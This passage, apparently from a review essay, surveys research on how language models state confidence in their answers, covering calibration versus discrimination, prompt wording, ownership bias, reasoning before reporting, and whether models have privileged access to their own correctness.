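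There is less evidence on discrimination alone. *Certainty robustness* (2026) gives each model a total score, which is positive if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7,876 and Llama 4 Scout scored −1,785. These totals can be used to rank the models, but they can't be converted to AUROC, so they don't measure how many errors a user would catch.

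### The same answer measured in different ways

Kim and Kang measured calibration and discrimination separately, and also found that comparisons between stated confidence and token probability depend heavily on how token probability is measured. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. Each model gave a short guess and a probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then varied only the text that came before the guess when they calculated its token probability, and kept the guess, the stated probability and the judgement of whether the guess was correct the same.

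In one version, that text was the question followed by "Answer:". In another, it was the full prompt that had produced the guess, which asked for a short guess and a probability. Token probability here is the geometric mean across tokens. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
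| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does when token probability is measured after the bare question, but worse when it is measured after the original prompt. The answers and stated confidences are the same in both cases. Measuring after the original prompt instead of the bare question raised the AUROC of token probability in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, it also changed which measure was better, and the difference between the two measures was statistically clear in both cases.

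The average ECE for token probability is almost the same after both prompts, but only because increases and decreases in individual combinations happened to cancel out. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, usually below the model's accuracy. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, above accuracy in every combination. Whether the higher probabilities improved calibration therefore depended on how accurate the model was. In individual combinations, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability changed by an average of 0.287 between prompts, about as much as the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.304).

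Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which ones improved AUROC. Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability made little difference to how token probability ranked the answers. A likely reason the short-guess instruction helped is the phrasing problem that Nakkiran and colleagues describe. After a bare question, a model might well begin a full sentence, whereas the instruction makes a short answer such as "Paris" the likely phrasing.

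Results from multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a letter, fit this explanation. Changing the prompt had little effect on calibration for four of the five models, and it never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. However, even the simpler prompt in that test told the model to give only a letter, so the two prompts differed less than in the main test. The prompt's effect on free answers was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the AUROC of token probability rose in only nine of the 20 combinations.

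Grading also affects the results. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it or is part of it, lowered average accuracy on three of the four datasets from 0.493 to 0.387. After the bare question, the stricter grading alone moved the difference in ECE by 0.181 in favour of token probability. Strict grading can make a model look overconfident by marking right answers wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked the supposed errors on 100 trivia questions by hand and found that three of Claude Sonnet 5's and four of DeepSeek Flash's were correct answers.

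Kim and Kang's main test holds the stated number fixed, so it can't show whether that number is stable. To test stability, they inserted an answer they chose into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. For two correct wordings of the same answer, the models' stated confidence was on average 0.15 higher for the main reference form than for the first listed alternative. The reference form was also closer to what the models usually wrote, so the models may have been responding partly to familiar wording.

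The models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer slightly more confidence than another model's wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) examines a related effect. The stated numbers were not arbitrary, though, since answers taken from unrelated questions got an average confidence of only 0.18.

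These experiments cover short factual answers from open models that didn't reason before replying, so commercial models may behave differently. The results still matter for any study that uses token probability to check whether stated confidence is faithful. A researcher who measures token probability after a bare question could conclude that a model states its confidence badly, when the problem is the comparison. Kim and Kang don't think any prompt is neutral, and they recommend measuring token probability under the prompt people will use and reporting that prompt in full.

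A calibration score for a single prompt would show none of this. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) therefore also test whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of a prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. They note that a well-calibrated method can still fail these tests.

### What a calibration test cannot show

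Ferdous describes a model that behaves much like a forecaster who always gives 70%. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, to identify the food in 100 photographs, then repeated the test with darker, blurrier and otherwise degraded copies, for a total of 19 versions. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every version.

When the photographs had lost most of their detail, the model was still right 92% of the time, and its stated confidence was close to that on average. But the AUROC for stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.95 for token probability. The model made only eight mistakes, and the 95% interval for the 0.50 runs from 0.30 to 0.70. When the photographs were very dark, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence was still 87%, so the model's calibration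 on the other photographs had depended on their being easy.

Ferdous also used the original photographs to fit a formula for rescaling the model's confidences. The formula cut the expected calibration error on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. A developer can therefore achieve almost perfect calibration on one set of questions without giving the model any new information about which of its answers are wrong.

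Good discrimination is more informative, but it doesn't show that a model's stated confidence draws on its own internal state either. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and 35 of 100 hard ones. A simple program that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones assigns 95% confidence to every easy question and 35% to every hard one. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published results. Yet the program uses no information about the model except its record, and it can't distinguish right from wrong answers among questions of the same kind.

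ConfidenceBench may not test direct self-report, because it mixes calculations that are easy for most models with questions that they lack the information to answer. A model could get much of its Brier score by recognising which kind of question it faces. It would then be answering a question about the world, how hard such questions are, rather than reporting directly on itself. Its stated confidence would still help a user decide when to check an answer.

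To separate a question's general difficulty from a model's self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size and design, A and B, on different collections of text. They then compared the models' P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, which a shared sense of difficulty can't explain, but the differences are small.

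The researchers then trained both models to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. A and B predicted A's correct answers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own correct answers better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846). So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but a different model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers can predict almost as well.

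P(IK) also changes with what is in the prompt. A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho. The increase was appropriate, since the article made the model much more likely to answer correctly. But the model could have produced both figures by estimating how easy the question was to answer from the prompt. Misleading hints for math problems partly fooled it, as one would expect if it rated hints by how helpful they looked.

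Sometimes it isn't clear which claim a stated confidence refers to. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, models tended to report 25% confidence, although the better ones guessed right more often than that. They may have been repeating the prompt's description of a random guess. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they didn't answer, but the share of refusals that came with a 0 ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave figures such as 0.95 or 0.98 instead, which Şenol and colleagues think may express confidence in the decision not to answer. If so, a calibration test that counted these refusals as wrong answers would score a reasonable 0.98 as severe overconfidence.

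## What changes when the question to the model changes

A researcher can change a confidence question in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has answered "Paris". The researcher can ask how likely the answer is to be right or how confident the model is that it is right. She can present "Paris" as the model's own answer or as somebody else's. She can also ask for a number immediately or let the model reason first. The choice between "how likely" and "how confident" most closely matches the difference between asking the underlying question and asking for a direct self-report, but researchers seem to have tested it least.

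### "How likely" and "how confident"

Published prompts often blend a question about the model's confidence with a question about whether an answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model "your previous answer" and tells it to classify "your confidence" according to "how likely the answer above is to be correct", so the model has to treat the two questions as one to follow the instruction. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) gives the example "How confident are you that the answer is correct?", which refers to the model's confidence but doesn't specify whose answer it is. The prompt in *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) describes how "a language model" answered a question and ends "How certain are you of the model's answer?", but the paper counts the reply as the model's confidence in its own answer.

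*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) found that the reliability of a model's stated confidence depends greatly on the prompt. Very small models did better with simple prompts, and large models with more complex ones. The paper compared whole prompting methods, so its results can't show whether a single word such as "confident" makes a difference.

Smaller changes of wording seem to matter little. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested 11 models with ten versions of each prompt, including requests for the "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" that "your answer" is correct. It measured how much a model's confidence varied when the meaning of its answer stayed the same. For stated confidence, the average standard deviation was 0.01 on a set of science questions and 0.02 on a set of questions about less common facts.

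This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' stated confidence hardly changed when the answer changed either. The paper also measures how much more a model's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases of one answer. Stated confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07 on the two sets, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). A model that gives 95% confidence for almost everything will also give 95% after almost any rewording. Every version also says "your answer", so none is fully impersonal.

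### The model's own answer and somebody else's

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, examines why chatbots are less well calibrated than base models. The paper tests base and instruction-trained versions of six open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion. It tests the instruction-trained versions with and without their chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's.

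The results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, are based on the probability each model assigned to each of the four answer letters. The table averages the results over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.681 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 0.718 | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 0.729 | 0.220 | 0.232 |

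Instruction tuning raised the calibration error by about 13 points, and the chat template added another 2.7, so most of the increase came from the training. Asking for confidence explicitly didn't remove the difference between base and tuned models.

The researchers then showed the tuned models a question with an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. They measured confidence by P(True), by asking for a percentage, and by asking for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were in an answer when it appeared as their own.

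| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

The difference is positive in every cell, but the larger Llama model's stated confidence barely changed. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern as the open models, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on math word problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU without the answer options, where the averages ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

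Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. They suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own answer because it would have given a different one if it had been unsure. Stated confidence would then partly express commitment to an answer the model has already given.

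However, the models had not given these answers. The researchers attributed all four options to each model in turn, including ones it would never have chosen, and they don't report the effect separately for the option it preferred. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to an answer attributed to it, which may differ from how it responds to one it has produced. A model that believed the attribution would also have some reason to be more confident, because an option chosen by a model with 73% accuracy is more likely to be right than one picked at random, which is right 25% of the time.

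Even allowing for that, the confidences were too high. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The wording also changed. Requests for a percentage or a phrase referred to "your answer" when the answer was the assistant's and "the answer" when it was the user's. Some of the effect might come from the word "your". Both versions asked "how confident are you", so the experiment doesn't compare that wording with "how likely is it".

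Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. But three quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have reduced this error. With this framing, the average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. A constant confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, so only the phrases did better than that.

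Lower confidence explains only part of the improvement. For phrases, the Brier scores of the two Qwen3 models fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.06, which is impossible unless the models also got better at telling right options from wrong ones. Those two scores are better than any the base models achieved by any method in the study, so they particularly need replication.

### Evidence stated as fact or as hearsay

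*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) changed who vouched for the evidence instead of who gave the answer. The question was always impersonal: "how likely is it that the following statement is true?" A model read the caption of a photograph and gave the probability of a statement about the scene. In separate conversations, it also read a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

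Jhang tested 15 set-ups, including several current commercial models, on 120 or 240 captions each. When the new sentence was presented as something the model had "learned", the probability moved in the expected direction in all 15, by an average of 16 to 29 points. With "someone said", the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of them. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model.

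It is reasonable to give hearsay somewhat less weight than a known fact, since people can be wrong about what they report. But hearsay should rarely support the opposite conclusion, and the share of sentences that moved the probability in the wrong direction also rose in the three set-ups Jhang ran first: from 9% to 12% for gpt-6.1-sol, from 15% to 17% for Qwen3-8B and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2-7B. We can't tell whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

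The answer to an impersonal question can therefore still depend on more than the content of the evidence. The effect of the wording also differed between models. "Someone said" cut OLMo-2-7B's response to supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 and left its response to opposing ones unchanged. For gpt-6.1-sol, most of the reduction was in the response to opposing sentences, which fell from 24.7 points to 16.5.

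### Asking for alternatives or several estimates

Koriat and colleagues had people write down a reason against their answer. A similar approach with language models is to ask for several candidate answers, each with a probability, so that the model has to consider more than its first choice. Jhang reports that Tian and colleagues found that, on two sets of questions, asking GPT-4 for four candidates gave a lower ECE than asking for one, but on trivia it gave a higher ECE. Later researchers found that the candidates' confidences often add up to more than 100%.

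Jhang also asked the model for five estimates of a single statement's probability, each with a weight, and used the weighted average as the model's answer. The table compares this answer with a single estimate. "Extreme" means at most 5% or at least 95%, and "movement" is the average shift in the expected direction after the model "learned" a sentence.

| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five |
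|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

Asking for five estimates instead of one made extreme answers much rarer, but it also made the two small models less responsive to evidence. Supporting sentences lowered Qwen3-8B's probability 14% of the time with one estimate and 34% of the time with five. gpt-6.1-sol became only slightly less responsive.

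A second preprint, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), tested whether the same format reduces familiar errors of judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Of 45 tests planned in advance, some of which concerned the errors themselves and not the format, 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect clearly exceeded the size that Jhang had set beforehand as worth caring about, and it was harmful. Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the model's average shortfall by about 10 points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4 points.

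The results for irrelevant numbers were just as uneven. The index of their influence runs from 0, where a random number has no effect on the model's estimates, to 1, where the estimates follow it fully. Using five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

In a follow-up experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them to compute the average. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.8 points on word problems that require updating a probability, and by 2.1 points on problems that describe the same facts positively or negatively. It also widened the gap between the positive and negative versions by 3.9 points. Using the weights to compute the average changed these figures by less than 0.1 point. Asking for weights had therefore altered the estimates themselves, so a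 researcher who does this to learn more about a model's uncertainty may be changing what she wants to measure.

The order of the output can also matter. On four word problems, gpt-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points with one estimate, 19.3 with five, and 7.3 when it gave a single estimate before listing five in ascending order. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding errors were 29.9, 18.3 and 14.8. Four problems are too few to recommend a format, and nobody independent of Jhang has yet confirmed the larger results. Without testing a particular model, there is currently no good reason to expect that asking it for more numbers will improve its confidence estimates.

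### Reasoning before reporting

The evidence for letting some models reason first is better. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained to write out long reasoning with ordinary counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. They told both kinds to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then to choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

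The advantage doesn't come only from getting more answers right. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). In the paper's tables, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode have identical figures on all six sets, which needs checking because one model's figures may be a copying mistake. This matters because Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning, so it would otherwise provide the cleanest comparison.

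To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the text that one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had written and asked for the answer and confidence again. The table gives the results on two sets of factual questions, where accuracy changed little.

| Text before the report | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
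| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passage about the model's own confidence had little effect on calibration. But removing the alternatives it had considered, leaving only the steps that supported its answer, made calibration about as bad as with no reasoning at all. This resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding that supporting reasons add almost nothing. It also suggests that the model reached better-calibrated confidence mainly by considering the underlying question, much as someone using the transparency method would.

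The comparison is not quite even, because this model rarely reasoned about its confidence unprompted. The researchers had inserted an opening sentence to make it do so, and the resulting passage may have been perfunctory. Another model, GPT-4.1, also edited out the alternatives. But another test supports the same explanation. When Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning to imitate, calibration and discrimination improved for all three. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029.

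Reasoning can also make calibration worse. Yoon and colleagues asked models for their confidence at ten points during their reasoning and again at the end. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily, but on NonambigQA the ordinary models had their best Brier scores before any reasoning and worse scores at the end. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning may simply justify the first answer. Adding "Wait" to the end of reasoning models' text to make them continue did not reliably improve calibration, so length alone does not explain the difference.

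Long reasoning doesn't eliminate overconfidence either, since these models still rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Jhang also cites a study of everyday inferences in which people gave graded probabilities while reasoning models tended towards 0% or 100%, whether they were allowed a lot of reasoning or a little. In Jhang's own test on 30 captions, a few sentences of reasoning reduced the share of extreme answers from 13% to 9% for gpt-4o-mini and from 18% to 11% for gpt-4.1-mini.

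A report made after reasoning may also describe a different state from a report made immediately. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model answers "Cleisthenes" every time they interrupt its reasoning. Its confidence rises when it recalls a supporting fact, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects him. A user who wants the best estimate should generally use the last confidence figure. Someone who wants to know how confident the model was before it started reasoning needs the first, as Gertler's rain example suggests. Which figure is relevant for predicting what a model will do depends on whether it acts before or after reasoning.

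### An experiment that would change only the wording

There may be no published experiment that compares "How likely is it that p?" with "How confident are you that p?" and keeps everything else the same, but it would be easy to run. A researcher would collect a model's answers to several hundred factual questions, then show the model each question and answer in a new conversation. She would ask either "How likely is it that the answer is correct?" or "How confident are you that the answer is correct?", and request a number from 0 to 100 without reasoning. Both versions should say "the answer", because saying "your answer" in only one would introduce a second difference.

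Comparing one impersonal wording with one personal wording would not be enough, because the two might differ in effect for reasons unrelated to their meaning. A researcher would need several wordings of each kind, and would check whether the two groups differ from each other more than the wordings within each group do. About 440 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points, if the difference between a model's two replies to the same question has a standard deviation of 15 points.

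She could then place the answer in the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and ask the model for the number immediately or after it has reasoned. Testing all eight combinations of wording, position and timing would show the effect of each change separately, and whether, for example, the personal wording matters only when the answer appears as the model's own.

If a model gives higher numbers on average when asked "How confident are you?" than when asked "How likely is it?", that doesn't show it is answering two different questions, since "confident" might just tend to go with higher numbers in human writing. A better test uses questions on which the model's samples agree much more often than they are right, such as questions about common misconceptions. If "How confident are you?" produces a direct self-report, the replies should follow sampling agreement more closely, to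 the extent that agreement measures the model's state. If "How likely is it?" makes the model assess the answer afresh, the replies should follow accuracy more closely, at least where the model has information that counts against its answer.

The two wordings might also produce the same numbers. If they did, the model could be assessing the answer from scratch each time or reporting the same internal state each time, and we couldn't tell which from its replies alone.

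## Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

Testing a second model can provide evidence that a model's own replies can't. If a model's confidence depends on something only it can detect, it should predict its own right and wrong answers better than another model can. If its confidence depends only on how hard the question looks, another model should predict those answers about as well. Nisbett and Wilson tested people the same way by comparing readers' reports with observers' guesses.

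The comparison has to account for differences in ability. A strong model may predict a weak model's mistakes better than the weak model does because it can answer more of the questions correctly, even if the weak model has some information about itself that the strong model lacks. Researchers therefore usually have each model predict both itself and the other.

### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. When they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They regard this claim as an imitation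 of how people talk about writing. But they accept as introspective a case in which Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature was low. A model has no direct access to that setting, but it can infer it from how unusual its own text is.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her and shows her the thermometer. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever helped to cause it, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

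Without the limit on computation, no model could have privileged access, because a researcher with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could work out anything about its internal states. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* sets a similar condition by comparing a model with a second model that has equal resources for training and answering and can see the first model's inputs and outputs.

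Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always labelled their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used to generate one another's sentences. The model that had written a sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none beat chance.

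This result has little bearing on confidence. The software applies the temperature setting after the model has computed its probabilities, so there was little reason to expect the model to detect it. A tie at chance level also can't show that a model and its observers use the same information, because none of them seem to have any information about the temperature. Correctness is a better test because both models and outside observers can predict it fairly well.

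### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, two open models of similar size. Each model answered thousands of MMLU questions in its own words, and a judge model marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 of these results to predict whether a particular model, either itself or the other, would answer correctly, and tested it on about 3,500 other questions. This extends P(IK) to predictions about another model. In another condition, the predictor also saw the answer.

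| Predictor | Model predicted | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.776 | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When Qwen and Llama saw only the question, they were about equally accurate at predicting whether Qwen would answer it correctly, and the same was true of predictions about Llama. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness.

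The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%, so a program that always predicted success would be about as accurate as the trained models. AUROC is more informative because such a program would score 0.5. By this measure, Qwen predicted its own success somewhat better than Llama did (0.763 against 0.732), while the two predicted Llama's success almost equally well. On average, the AUROC was 0.755 when a model predicted its own success and 0.743 when it predicted the other's.

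In the paper, two pairs of smaller models show differences in the same direction, of 0.009 and 0.005. However, when Qwen2.5-7B learned to predict itself in two separate comparisons, its AUROC was 0.730 in one and 0.719 in the other, a change about as large as the apparent advantage. The data are therefore compatible with either a very small advantage or none.

When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answer was correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check whether the answer is true. A model that checks its own answer has only the knowledge that produced it, so it will probably accept an answer based on a false belief.

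Ability mattered even more when the researchers tested five small models without training them. Qwen3-8B predicted each model's correctness better than any of the others did, including its own. It predicted Gemma-3-4B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.822, while Gemma predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.587.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. This "generalized correctness model" predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835). It was trained on eight times as many examples, but most were about other models. The examples from other models presumably helped because models find many of the same questions hard.

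The generalized model also worked for Phi-3-mini, even though its training data included none of Phi-3-mini's answers. The generalized model's AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record and 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's P(True). The comparison with P(True) is uneven, because Phi-3-mini had no training in predicting correctness. But the other comparison shows that a predictor can predict a model's mistakes well without being trained on that model's answers. When the researchers trained a version without information about which model had given each answer, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

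### Questions that only one of two models gets right

A model may have private information about whether its answers are correct even if another model predicts their correctness equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that shared mistakes can hide this information. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If each model had perfect private knowledge of whether it was about to answer correctly, it could predict the other's results on the factual questions with about 80% accuracy by reporting on itself. If that knowledge were weak, a model's advantage in predicting itself could be too small to notice.

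Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They trained probes on the activations each model produced after reading a question but before answering it, rather than asking the models for predictions. To predict Llama's success, for example, they compared a probe on Llama's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question. They trained the probes on all the questions and selected the disagreements only when scoring the probes.

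On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The table shows the results on the disagreements. Each figure is the AUROC from the model's own activations minus the AUROC from the best alternative, averaged over the network's layers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and MATH contains competition problems.

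| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

Every model's own activations were the best predictor of its success on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but this wasn't true for any model on MATH. The researchers also found no advantage for a model's own activations on GSM1K, a set of simpler math word problems, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of those.

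They suggest that a model's success on a factual question depends on whether that model has stored the fact, whereas its success on a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem's structure, which is available to any model. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. This pattern fits their explanation, because other research locates the recall of facts in the middle layers.

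This is evidence of a small amount of private information. The paper also gives each advantage as a share of the distance between the best alternative and a perfect score. Those shares imply that the AUROC of a model's own probe on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA disagreements was only about 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. On the full TriviaQA set it was above 0.7. Other models therefore have most of the information about correctness that a probe can read.

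The method may overstate the advantage. On these questions the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success pushes the probe towards the wrong prediction. Even a real signal in a model's activations may not affect what the model says when someone asks how sure it is.

### Predicting what a model will say

The best evidence for privileged access is about predicting what a model will answer, not whether the answer will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their response to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. At first, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as if it had always guessed the most common answer.

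The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, and repeated the procedure with the roles reversed.

| Model predicted | Accuracy of GPT-4o | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.8% | 48.5% |

A difference in ability can't explain this pattern, because each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

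In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

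Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. This closely resembles the transparency method. Like Byrne's rule, it works only in one's own case, because another model that considers the question will arrive at its own answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that self-simulation would be privileged access, since nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but says introspection also requires computation about one's own computation.

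Self-simulation also explains why this result is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' findings. Suppose a model would say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. By simulating its answer, it can predict that the second character will be "y", but it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues note that whether an answer is correct depends on the facts, which the model can't access directly. Simulation could still help the model judge correctness if it could also detect how strongly it favours that answer over others, and they suggest that it might.

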